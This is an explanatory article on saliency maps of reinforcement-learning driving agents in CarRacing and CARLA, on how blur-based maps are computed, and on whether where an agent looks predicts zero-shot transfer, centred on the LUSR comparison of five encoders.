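# Saliency maps of reinforcement-learning driving agents, and whether where an agent looks predicts how well it transfers

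## Driving agents that learn from images, and what transfer means

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that shows how strongly each region affects the output of a trained neural network. Computer-vision researchers developed these maps to explain image classifiers. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts that others then applied them to agents that learn by trial and error, mostly to explore what those agents do. Driving suits this method because anyone can judge which parts of a road scene should matter to a driver. In *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2021) compared the maps of five agents in a simple racing game. They suggested that a map centred on the road might explain why one agent coped better than the others when the colours changed.

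### Learning to drive from pixels

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that controls the car. At each time step it receives an observation, here an image, and chooses an action, usually a steering angle with some throttle and brake. The simulator moves the car and returns the next image and a reward, a number that might be positive for progress and negative for a collision. The agent learns to increase its total reward without being told the correct steering angle. Its policy is the rule it learns for turning observations into actions.

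Training adjusts the agent to increase its return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

Actor-critic methods, a common choice for driving, train a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that estimates the return from the current situation. When a stretch of driving yields more reward than the critic predicted, training makes the actor's recent actions more likely, and when it yields less, less likely. Training also moves the critic's prediction towards what happened. The policy's output and the critic's value estimate both depend on the image, so a researcher can draw a saliency map for either.

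An encoder usually comes before the actor. It is a stack of network layers that compresses the image into a short vector called the latent representation. Some teams train the encoder together with the policy, while others train it beforehand and freeze it. An agent can fail in new surroundings because the encoder turns an unfamiliar image into an unfamiliar vector, or because the policy responds badly to a vector that is still informative.

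### CarRacing and CARLA

CarRacing shows the car from above, on a grey road that winds through green grass, with a new random track in every episode. According to Gymnasium's documentation page, *Car Racing*, the observation is a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, and the actions are steering, gas and brake. A strip of indicators along the bottom of the image shows the car's speed, steering position and a few other readings.

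The car gains 1000/N points for each track tile it visits, where N is the number of tiles on the track, and loses 0.1 points every frame. A car that completes the track in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. A car that drives far off the track loses 100 points and the episode ends. Gymnasium also ends any episode that reaches 1,000 frames, so a car that never moves finishes near −100, and one that covers half the track in that time scores 500 − 100 = 400. Researchers count the task as solved when the average score is above 900. The agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) averaged 914 over 100 consecutive trials.

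The game is crude, but researchers still use it because its colours are easy to change. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) made versions with green, red and blue grass and one with the camera further away. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports experiments on the same kinds of variation.

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced a much more realistic simulator, a three-dimensional city with buildings, pedestrians and other traffic. The agent views the road through a camera on the car. Users can set the weather and the time of day, and the first release offered 18 combinations of nine weather conditions and two kinds of light, midday and sunset. The simulator can also label every pixel by what it depicts (road, lane marking, vegetation, vehicle and so on), so a researcher can calculate how much of a saliency map falls on the road.

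CARLA has no standard reward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues rewarded speed and distance covered towards the goal, and penalized collision damage and straying onto the sidewalk or into the opposite lane. Other teams use different terms and weights, so raw scores from two CARLA studies are seldom comparable.

### Source domain, target domain and the transfer ratio

The source domain is the set of visual conditions in which an agent trains. The target domain is the changed set of conditions in which researchers test it. Xing and colleagues give the example of a sunny day and a rainy day, and they spell out what has to stay fixed for the comparison to make sense. The available actions must be identical, and the car's response to them and the way it earns reward must be nearly so; only the images differ. (Real rain also makes the road slippery, which a purely visual test leaves out.)

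Zero-shot transfer is performance in the target domain without further training there. Work on "transfer learning" typically lets the agent adjust over several episodes in the new conditions, whereas zero-shot tests allow no practice (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem formally. A "context", such as a weather setting or a random seed, fixes one version of the task. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return on the test contexts.

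The transfer ratio is the score in the target domain divided by the score in the source domain. For example, a hypothetical agent that averages 800 points on green grass (the source) and 600 on red (the target) has a ratio of 600/800 = 0.75. Another that averages 500 on green and 475 on red has a ratio of 0.95. The second agent has the higher ratio but scores lower on red grass, so the ratio should be reported with the raw scores. Kirk and colleagues make a similar criticism of the generalisation gap, which is the training score minus the test score, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

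The ratio is also hard to interpret when scores are negative. If an agent falls from 800 to −80, its ratio is −0.1, but that figure depends on where CarRacing sets its zero. One remedy is to subtract a random policy's score from both numbers first, so that zero means "no better than chance". Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) normalise their returns this way in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

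In their CARLA experiment, agents learned to drive on a four-lane highway in bright, mostly clear weather. An agent whose encoder was trained from scratch lost 79 per cent of its return under the weaker set of weather changes and 87 per cent under the stronger set, which included fog at night. These losses correspond to transfer ratios of roughly 0.21 and 0.13. When Jones and colleagues instead used a frozen encoder pretrained on a large collection of photographs, the losses fell to 6 and 33 per cent. Both agents faced the same weather, so the weather alone cannot explain why the first agent lost so much.

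The original CARLA experiments also showed this problem. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested their reinforcement-learning agent in unseen weather, its success rate on routes with one turn fell from 34 to 16 per cent, although it had trained in four kinds of weather. A network trained to imitate human drivers went from 89 to 90 per cent on the same routes. Later methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) still describes agents that learn from pixels as sensitive to small unseen shifts in background, lighting or camera position. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, its method raised the average zero-shot score of the algorithm it builds on from 40.2 to 131.8.

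### High scores from cues that later change

An agent can earn a high score in the source domain by using a cue that will be worthless in the target domain. Suppose a CarRacing agent steers by a blend of two readings of its distance from the middle of the road. It takes the reading p from the shape of the grey surface and the reading g from where the green begins, and it steers in proportion to

αp + (1 − α)g,

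with α somewhere between 0 and 1. While the grass is always the same green, the two readings agree. Every value of α then gives the same steering and the same score, and training has no reason to prefer one over another. Now turn the grass red, so that g becomes noise. An agent with α near 1 drives on as before, and an agent with α near 0 leaves the road. Their source scores were identical.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a linear control problem with this structure. If the agent trains on a single level, any mix of features shared across levels and features specific to that level is optimal. In a simplified one-step case, they show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot remove the part that depends on the level.

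Song and colleagues found the same thing in a real game. They trained an agent to play *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding it for moving to the right. Its saliency map highlighted the scoreboard and timer, which change as the agent progresses through a level. Another agent, trained to play while seeing only the scoreboard, still reached the full training reward of 5,000. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average score on unseen levels by about 10 per cent, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The gain was modest, so the scoreboard was only part of what kept these agents from generalising.

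A change in grass colour can disrupt an agent earlier, in the encoder. Ricciardi and colleagues describe an agent that learns to race in spring and fails in summer because its encoder maps the recoloured images to entirely different latent representations. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* reports direct measurements from about 800 matched frames with green and red grass, where even corresponding frames had latent vectors with low similarity. A policy that receives such vectors is working from unfamiliar inputs, even if it steered well before.

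The source score doesn't reveal any of this. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that training and testing in one environment masks an agent's reliance on shortcuts. Among the encoders that Jones and colleagues compared in CARLA, the correlation between return in the training conditions and return under the hardest weather was −0.22. With so few encoders, the negative sign means little, but the result doesn't support choosing an agent by its training score.

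### Two meanings of "attention"

Researchers use the word "attention" for two different things. Xing and colleagues use it for what a saliency map shows, which is the regions of the image that the agent's output depends on. Researchers make such a map by measuring a trained agent from outside. For instance, they blur one small region at a time and record how much the output changes, or they calculate the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. This works for any network that takes images.

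Attention weights, by contrast, are numbers inside certain networks, which use them to decide how much each part of the input contributes to later layers. Tang and colleagues built a CarRacing agent on this principle. Their program cuts the image into N patches and computes an N-by-N matrix

A = softmax((XW_k)(XW_q)ᵀ / √d),

where X holds one patch per row, d is the length of a row, W_k and W_q are small learned matrices, and the softmax makes each row of A sum to 1. Adding up each column gives every patch an importance score. Only the few patches with the highest scores go on to the part of the network that chooses the action.

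Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, argue that a built-in bottleneck of this kind gives more assurance that the highlighted regions cause the agent's actions than an outside measurement does. They concede that their attention maps may not fully explain a decision. A high weight means that information from a region gets through, but the later layers may not use it. Attention weights and saliency can therefore differ for the same agent on the same frame. In what follows, "attention" alone refers to saliency, and "attention weights" refers to the numbers inside the network.

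### From a map to a forecast

In practice, we want to know whether saliency maps from the source domain alone can identify, before any test, the agent that will fail in the target domain. The *Sonic* case is encouraging, as is an experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017). The experiment added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen in three Atari games to show an expert's next move. Saliency maps clearly distinguished agents trained with these hints from control agents trained with random pixels in the same place.

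Other results show that saliency maps can mislead. In Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests sound play, but Blüml and colleagues report that such agents infer the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle and do worse when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently. A map can also suggest a weakness that turns out to matter little. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network that had learned to predict reward in *Seaquest* and whose saliency map highlighted the score display. Without the display, the network's predictions became noisy, as the map suggested they would, but an agent trained on those predictions played about as well as one trained with the display in place.

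Scoreboards and hint pixels are also easy cases, because a person can quickly see that they have nothing to do with playing well. The border between road and grass is harder to judge, because it is useful for steering but looks different when the grass turns red.

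## How a blur-based saliency map is computed, and what it registers on a road

A saliency map of a driving agent may highlight the border between road and grass, or the bare surface in the middle of the road. The meaning of either highlight depends on how the researchers made the map. For their racing agents, Xing and colleagues cite the blur-based method that Greydanus and colleagues introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*.

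### Blurring a patch and rerunning the network

Each Atari agent was a single network with a memory. It received one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time and produced a policy and a value estimate. To test whether such a network uses the ball in Pong, one would ideally remove only the ball, but something has to fill the gap. A grey square adds new edges and a new colour, and might even make an image classifier more confident that the picture contains an elephant. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, considered filling the gap with a constant colour, random noise or a blurred version of the image. Greydanus and colleagues chose the blur, which makes the ball's position less certain and adds little that is new.

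The procedure starts with a copy A of the whole frame I, softened by a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. A mask M then picks out the patch by giving every pixel a weight that depends on its distance d from the chosen point (i, j):

M = exp(−d²/50).

This is a Gaussian with a variance of 25, scaled so that its peak is 1. The weight falls to 0.61 at a distance of 5 pixels, 0.14 at 10 and 0.01 at 15. The altered frame blends the original with the blurred copy:

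Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Take a pixel 5 pixels away from the chosen point, with a value of 0.8 in the original and 0.5 in the blurred copy. Its new value is 0.8 × 0.39 + 0.5 × 0.61, or about 0.62.

The network then runs on the altered frame, with its memory of the earlier frames left intact. Greydanus and colleagues compare the logits before and after. These are the raw scores, one for each action, which a softmax turns into probabilities. If u is the list of logits for the original frame and u′ the list for the altered one, the saliency of the point is half the squared distance between them:

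S = ½‖u − u′‖² = ½[(u₁ − u′₁)² + (u₂ − u′₂)² + …].

Suppose the actions are left, straight and right, with logits of 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, which give probabilities of 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14. Blurring a patch of the verge changes the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0.5, which raises the probability of turning left from 0.23 to 0.38. The saliency of the patch is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits, or ½(0.4² + 0.4² + 0²) = 0.16.

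Suppose that blurring a different patch raises all three logits by 0.4. The saliency is ½ × 3 × 0.4² = 0.24, higher than for the first patch, but the probabilities don't change, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A map based on logits can therefore highlight a region that has no effect on what the agent does. Greydanus and colleagues preferred logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) instead used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is about 0.06 for the first patch and zero for the second.

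The choice of measure may matter little in practice. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) tried both measures on simulated robot arms that reach for a target, and the maps looked similar. The blur caused more trouble, because some agents mistook the blurred spot for the target, which meant the blur had added information. The researchers replaced it with a patch cut from the average of many frames, which is roughly what an agent would usually see there.

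The value estimate V has its own saliency map, computed as ½(V − V′)². The policy and value maps can differ a good deal, since a feature may affect the value estimate without affecting the agent's next action. Greydanus and colleagues usually draw the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

Each blur gives the saliency of one point, so the network has to run again for every point tested. Greydanus and colleagues save time by testing only every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 reruns on an 80 by 80 frame instead of 6,400. The mask is wide enough to blur the pixels in between, and even a pixel midway between four test points gets a weight of 0.78 from each. Interpolation fills in the rest of the map, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021) explain in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, a later comparison of four such methods.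 *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a worked example from the xaitk-saliency software library, reproduces the procedure with the same spacing and the same two Gaussian widths.

A CarRacing frame of 96 by 96 pixels needs 400 reruns at this spacing. For a CARLA agent with images of 128 by 128 pixels, Xing and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds per map on a 2018 graphics card. The camera delivered a new image every 0.05 seconds, so about 19 frames arrived while each map was being computed. This is too slow for live display in a car on such hardware, but it doesn't much hinder research, since 10,000 maps would take under three hours.

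The brightness of a saliency map has no natural unit. The code notebook for *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* multiplies policy saliency by 200 and value saliency by 100 for display. Doubling all of an agent's logits quadruples its saliency everywhere. Comparisons between agents therefore have to use the shape of the maps, unless someone first puts the maps on a common scale.

### Steering angles and latent representations

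Atari agents choose among a few buttons, whereas most driving agents output numbers for steering, throttle and brake, so there are no logits to compare. The simplest substitute is half the squared change in the steering value. Many agents output a Gaussian distribution over steering angles, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and sample from it during training. For these agents, we can measure how far the mean moves, as *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark, does for agents in simulated control tasks.

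The KL divergence also works here. If the blur shifts the mean by Δμ and leaves σ alone, it equals

(Δμ)²/(2σ²),

which is the Atari formula with steering measured in units of its own spread. A shift of 0.1 scores 0.5 when σ is 0.1, and only 0.02 when σ is 0.5. Two agents that turn the wheel equally far in response to the same blur can thus get very different scores because one of them steers more randomly.

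Adding the squared changes in steering, throttle and brake gives a single map, but the output whose values change most will dominate it. Making a separate map for each output avoids this. Xing and colleagues do not say how they adapted the Atari formula to continuous actions, so readers cannot tell which of these quantities their maps show.

Most of their agents also act on a latent representation, here called z, instead of the image. The usual method is to blur the image, encode it again, pass the new z to the policy, and compare the policy's output with the original output. The resulting map reflects both the encoder and the policy, so a region can be dark because the encoder discards it or because the policy ignores the part of z that represents it.

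Some researchers measure the change at an earlier layer instead of at the output. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, applies the same formula to the last hidden layer. The two measurements can differ greatly. Suppose the latent representation z has two entries and the steering value equals the first. If blurring some grass changes z by (0.3, 0.9), the saliency is ½(0.09 + 0.81) = 0.45 at z but ½ × 0.09 = 0.045 at the steering output. A map made from z would therefore give the grass ten times the saliency that a map made from the steering output would. An encoder that has learned to reconstruct whole images will respond to blurring almost anywhere, so the choice of layer also affects how diffuse the map looks.

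### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency, also called Jacobian saliency, calculates the derivative of the output f with respect to each pixel, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, instead of blurring the image. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. In the CARLA test, this took Xing and colleagues 0.0021 seconds per map, about 460 times less than the blur method. But a derivative describes an infinitely small change to a single pixel, and the changes that would affect the output most are often unlike anything in a real image. Greydanus and colleagues developed the blur method because Jacobian maps of game-playing agents were generally poor. They describe it as an approximate gradient too, but one taken only in the direction of a plausible change, a local loss of sharpness. In CARLA, the gradient maps were noisy and highlighted the centre of the image in every frame, whereas the blur maps picked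 out nearby vehicles and the kerb. More refined gradient methods can do much better. On a toy task in which an agent fetches a green object, Xing and colleagues scored how well each map separated pixels that clearly mattered from those that clearly did not, with 1 as a perfect score. The plain gradient scored 0.840, the blur method 0.989, and guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, 0.993.

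### What the maps picked up in Atari games

In the hint-pixel experiment, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents with a known flaw: they could copy the expert's next move from dots on the screen. After three million frames, these agents and the controls all scored at or above human level, and the researchers could tell the two kinds apart only from their saliency maps, not by watching them play. This is good evidence that the method can find a cue when the network depends on it heavily. The test also favours a blur-based method, because small isolated dots lose most of their contrast when blurred.

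The researchers then asked 31 students at Oregon State University to compare two Breakout agents, a control and one that relied on the hints. The students watched videos of both without saliency maps, answered questions, and then watched the same videos with the maps added.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The agent relying on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
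| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 before seeing the maps to 18 afterwards. The students also said what they thought each agent mainly used. For the flawed agent, 67.7 per cent named the ball before seeing the maps, and the same percentage named the hint pixels afterwards. The maps evidently helped, though a quarter of the students still chose the wrong agent. However, everyone saw the plain videos first and no group watched them twice without maps, so some of the improvement may come from a second viewing.

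Greydanus and colleagues also examined agents that played badly, including one that drove in Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. Its saliency map highlighted the distant mountains and not the car just ahead. They suggest that the agent used the mountains as an anchor for navigation, which would explain why it failed to avoid other racers. An earlier gradient map of an Enduro agent, in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015), looked more sensible. The part of the network that estimates value responded to the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The part that compares actions responded to little of the image when no car was in front.

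The explanation for the mountains is plausible, but Greydanus and colleagues did not remove the mountains to see whether the driving changed. They did not test their interpretation of *Frostbite* this way either, where the saliency map highlighted the agent's final goal at the top of the screen and not the platform it had to jump to next. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the maps showed that the agents did not track the ghosts. The researchers then checked the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty. Later studies have tested such interpretations more strictly by altering the game itself.

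The strong agents' maps are easy to misread. One Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map showed almost nothing apart from the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the ball's movement was so predictable that the agent hardly needed to watch it, and that the agent had overfitted to this opponent. But the method blurs only the current frame, so the network may still have relied on its memory of the ball from earlier frames without the map showing it. After the kill shot, the saliency moved to the ball, although neither paddle could now affect the point. Saliency measures how much the blur changes the network's output, whether or not that change affects the score.

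The researchers examined the agent's memory separately by shrinking its values by 1 per cent and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was greatest just before the ball hit the paddle. They call this result preliminary, since the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Driving agents with a memory present a similar problem, because a bend that was visible half a second ago may still guide the steering when the current frame's saliency map is dark.

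Maps of two other strong agents showed more about timing. In *Space Invaders*, the policy map highlighted the target alien before the shot, and the value map highlighted it when the hit was near. In *Breakout*, the value map suddenly highlighted one end of the brick wall, where the agent was about to dig a tunnel, and the highlight stayed there for 70 frames. Early in training, the maps were unfocused; later, they concentrated on fewer objects.

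### What the blur registers on a plain road

We can use the formulas alone to calculate what this method does on a plain road, under simple assumptions. The results below come from that calculation, not from an experiment.

The difference between the altered frame and the original is M ⊙ (A − I). Where the image is uniform, the blurred copy equals the original, so both the difference and the saliency are zero, however much the agent depends on that area. At a straight border between two flat colours, the blur changes the values of the nearest pixels by about half the contrast. The change drops to 16 per cent of the contrast at 3 pixels from the border and 2 per cent at 6. Any saliency at the centre of a plain road must therefore come from structure within reach of the mask, such as the edges of the road, a lane marking or the car itself.

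Consider a straight road that runs up the image, with flat grey tarmac, flat green grass and no markings. The agent uses only the two edges, which lie at a distance w on either side of the centre line. Treat each edge as a thin line, and assume that blurring it moves one output in proportion to the mask's weight there. Assume also that the effects of the two edges add up. If the chosen point lies x pixels to the right of the centre line, the output moves by

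r(x) = exp(−(x − w)²/50) + exp(−(x + w)²/50),

and the saliency is ½r(x)². The unit is the effect of blurring one edge at full weight.

If the road is 8 pixels wide, w is 4. At the centre of the road, both edges are 4 pixels away and each has a weight of 0.726, so the output moves by 1.452 and the saliency is 1.05. At one edge, that edge has a weight of 1 and the opposite edge, 8 pixels away, has a weight of 0.278, so the output moves by 1.278 and the saliency is 0.82. The map is therefore brightest in the middle of the road, which contains nothing the agent can use.

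On a road twice as wide, with w at 8, the edge now scores higher than the centre, at 0.51 against 0.15. The two scores are equal at a half-width of about 5.5 pixels, close to the mask's standard deviation of 5. In a view through the windscreen, the road narrows towards the horizon, so the same agent's saliency map would show two bright edges close to the car and a single bright strip further away.

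The effects can be assumed to add up for an output such as throttle if the agent slows down whenever an edge is hard to see. For steering, though, blurring the left edge may turn the wheel one way and blurring the right edge the other. The two effects would then cancel at the centre, giving zero saliency there whatever the road's width. Another possibility is that the agent has two outputs, each dependent on one edge, in which case the squared changes would add without cancelling.

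An agent might also manage with either edge alone and change its output only when both are blurred, which breaks the assumption of a linear response. If its output changes by the product of the two weights, the result is exp(−(2x² + 2w²)/50), which is always largest at x = 0. The saliency is faint on a wide road, but it appears centred on the road once the map is rescaled to full brightness.

| How the output responds to the edges | Centre, w = 4 | Edge, w = 4 | Centre, w = 8 | Edge, w = 8 |
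|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| A separate output for each edge | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Effects oppose each other | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Moves only if both edges blur | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

All four agents use only the same two edges, yet their maps range from centred to strictly edge-focused. When researchers compare agents on a single frame, the road's width is the same for every agent, so it cannot explain why one map is centred and another is not. The difference can come from how the agents combine the edges or from which parts of the road they use.

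A narrower mask would help to separate these explanations. With a standard deviation of 2 pixels instead of 5, the first agent in the table scores 0.04 at the centre of the narrow road and 0.50 at the edge, so the bright centre of its saliency map disappears. Any saliency that remains at the centre under the narrow mask must come from something much closer to the centre. The test points would also have to be closer together, and testing every second pixel of an 80 by 80 frame takes 1,600 reruns.

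A blur-based map can miss features that affect transfer, because blurring can leave an area's average colour unchanged. Suppose an agent's steering depends on the average greenness of a large grass field well away from the road. Blurring any part of the field's interior leaves it exactly as green as before, so the map is dark there. A gradient map would register the dependence, and so could a patch of average colour like the one Dai and colleagues used, provided that colour differs from the grass. If the grass turns red in the target domain, the agent may leave the road because of an area that its blur-based map showed as irrelevant.

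## How five CarRacing agents were compared, and what was concluded

Xing and colleagues' main aim was to design an encoder, intended to give the policy the same input whatever the colour of the grass. They tested it against four existing methods in CarRacing and CARLA. They devote one figure and one paragraph of their paper to saliency maps, which they offer as a possible explanation for the transfer scores.

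### How LUSR divides the latent representation

The method, LUSR (latent unified state representation), builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains an encoder and a decoder together on unlabelled images. The encoder turns each image into a vector, and the decoder learns to rebuild the image from that vector. A second term in the training objective keeps the vectors close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so a vector drawn at random from this distribution should decode into a plausible image.

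LUSR's encoder produces a vector in two parts. The domain-specific part, s, is meant to hold what stays the same in every frame of a domain, such as the colour of the grass. The domain-general part, g, is meant to hold what varies from frame to frame in all domains, such as the shape of the road, and it is the only part the policy receives. In the example settings of the public code, *LUSR* by KarlXing, s has 8 numbers and g has 16.

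Two training exercises, called cycles, push the information into the right part. In the forward cycle, the encoder processes two frames x₁ and x₂ from the same domain. The two frames then swap their domain-specific parts, and the decoder D must still rebuild each original:

D(s₂, g₁) ≈ x₁ and D(s₁, g₂) ≈ x₂.

Suppose that x₁ shows a left-hand bend and x₂ a straight road, both on green grass. The decoder has to draw the bend using s from the straight road, so information about the bend is useless in s and has to be in g. The swap does not constrain the colour in this way, because both frames are green and g could also hold the colour without any penalty.

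The reverse cycle is there to remove the colour from g. It draws a g at random and decodes it twice, with domain-specific parts from two different domains, say green and red. The result is two pictures of what should be the same road. The encoder then processes both pictures, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two domain-general parts it recovers:

L_reverse = ‖g₁′ − g₂′‖₁.

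If g had only two entries and the recovered values were (0.4, −1.1) and (0.6, −1.0), the penalty would be 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The encoder can bring it to zero by making g independent of the grass colour. It could also do so by giving every image the same g, but then the forward cycle would fail, because the decoder would have no information about which road to draw. Training minimises the sum of the two cycles' losses.

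Xing and colleagues checked the split by combining the s of a frame from the original game with the g of a frame from a recoloured version. The decoder drew the second frame's road in the first frame's colours. The separation looks clean in all four pairs they show.

### The rival methods and the versions of the game

The simplest rival method, VAE-Embedding, uses an ordinary VAE and gives the policy the whole vector. DARLA uses a VAE with a weight, β, that strengthens the distribution term to encourage each number in the vector to represent a separate feature of the scene. CURL trains its encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar vectors to different images. CycleGAN repaints a frame from the target domain in the style of the source domain, and the policy works from the repainted pixels.

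The original CarRacing game, labelled A1, was the source domain. The researchers made six altered versions as target domains, all with a different background colour from the original. The colour changes in these versions can also extend to the car and the road. B1 and B2 change only colours, while B3 and B4 also add patterns, such as a red blob at a fixed position in B4. C1 combines all the variations from the four B versions, and C2 has an entirely new background colour.

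LUSR's encoder trained on 100,000 random frames from each of five domains, A1 and B1 to B4. The policy then trained for 10 million steps in A1 alone, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic algorithm. Transfer to the B versions is therefore zero-shot for the policy but not for the encoder, which had already seen frames from them. Only C1 and C2 were new to both the policy and the encoder.

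They trained three models for each method, ran each for 100 episodes in every domain, and published the average score of the three. The table below gives the transfer ratios calculated from these scores, with the mean over the six target domains in the last column.

| Method | Source score, A1 | B1 (colour) | B2 (colour) | B3 (colour, pattern) | B4 (colour, pattern) | C1 (all changes) | C2 (new colour) | Mean ratio |
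|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 805 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| DARLA, β = 10 | 846 | 0.76 | 0.30 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DARLA, β = 30 | 851 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| DARLA, β = 100 | 779 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| VAE-Embedding | 817 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
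| CURL | 749 | 0.75 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| CycleGAN | 709 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

LUSR and CycleGAN score almost as well in the altered versions of the game as in the original. LUSR's only noticeable drop is in C1, which combines patterns and colours in a way its encoder was not trained on. The other methods drove about as well in the original game, where DARLA at β = 30 had the highest score, but each failed or scored much lower in at least some of the altered versions.

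The researchers also tested transfer after every million frames of training. LUSR and CycleGAN kept their transfer performance throughout, while DARLA's and VAE-Embedding's gradually declined. Xing and colleagues infer that domain-specific features in the latent representation increasingly affect the policy as training continues. This is plausible and fits the idea that training gives an agent no reason to stop using a cue that never changes in the source domain.

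### The CARLA scores

In CARLA, the car had to follow a curvy road without leaving its lane or hitting anything. The agents trained in late evening light for only 50,000 steps because the simulator is slow. The researchers then tested them at clear noon and in hard rain, this time picking the best of three models for each method and running it for ten episodes.

| Method | Evening (source) | Clear noon | Hard rain |
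|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 1,125 | 1,176 | 1,270 |
| DARLA | 842 | 194 | 188 |
| VAE-Embedding | 1,114 | 674 | 846 |
| CURL | 1,112 | 44 | 74 |
| CycleGAN | 334 | 334 | 333 |

LUSR did best in all three conditions. The CycleGAN agent had a transfer ratio of 1.00 in both target conditions but had barely learned to drive, which Xing and colleagues attribute to inefficient training from pixels. The VAE agent's behaviour changed as well as its score. It drove much more slowly at noon, averaging 744 steps per episode out of a maximum of 800, compared with 385 in the evening.

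The paper has no saliency maps of these CARLA agents. The suggestion about attention and transfer therefore rests on CarRacing alone.

### What the saliency maps led them to suggest

The saliency figure has example maps for all five methods. Xing and colleagues describe the LUSR agent's attention as the most centralised and mainly on the centre of the road. They describe the other four maps as much more diffuse, following the edges between road and grass more than the road itself. They accept that steering by the edges is sensible, but the contrast at an edge can change when the grass changes colour, which would make it harder for such an agent to generalise. They write that this "may explain" why LUSR transfers better than the other methods.

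The cautious wording contains two separate observations, one about how concentrated the saliency is and one about where it lies. A map with two thin bright lines along the edges of the road would be concentrated but not centred. On their project page, Xing and colleagues shorten the second observation to attention on "the road", which would also fit a map spread evenly over the whole road surface.

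A hypothetical example illustrates the proposed mechanism. Suppose the road has red, green and blue values of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and the grass has values of (0.4, 0.8, 0.4). The road and grass then differ by 0.4 in the green channel and are identical in the other two. If the grass turns red, with values of (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), they differ only in the red channel. An agent that locates the border from the green channel alone can no longer find it, which is the failure that Xing and colleagues have in mind.

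Another agent might add up the three channels before it looks for a border. It finds the same step of 0.4 on green grass and on red grass, so it drives as before. The two agents can still have identical saliency maps on green grass, because blurring the border changes only the green channel and both agents respond equally to that change. An agent whose map focuses on edges can therefore transfer well or badly, because transfer depends on how the agent detects the edge and the map shows only where the agent looks.

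### CycleGAN transfers well with a diffuse map

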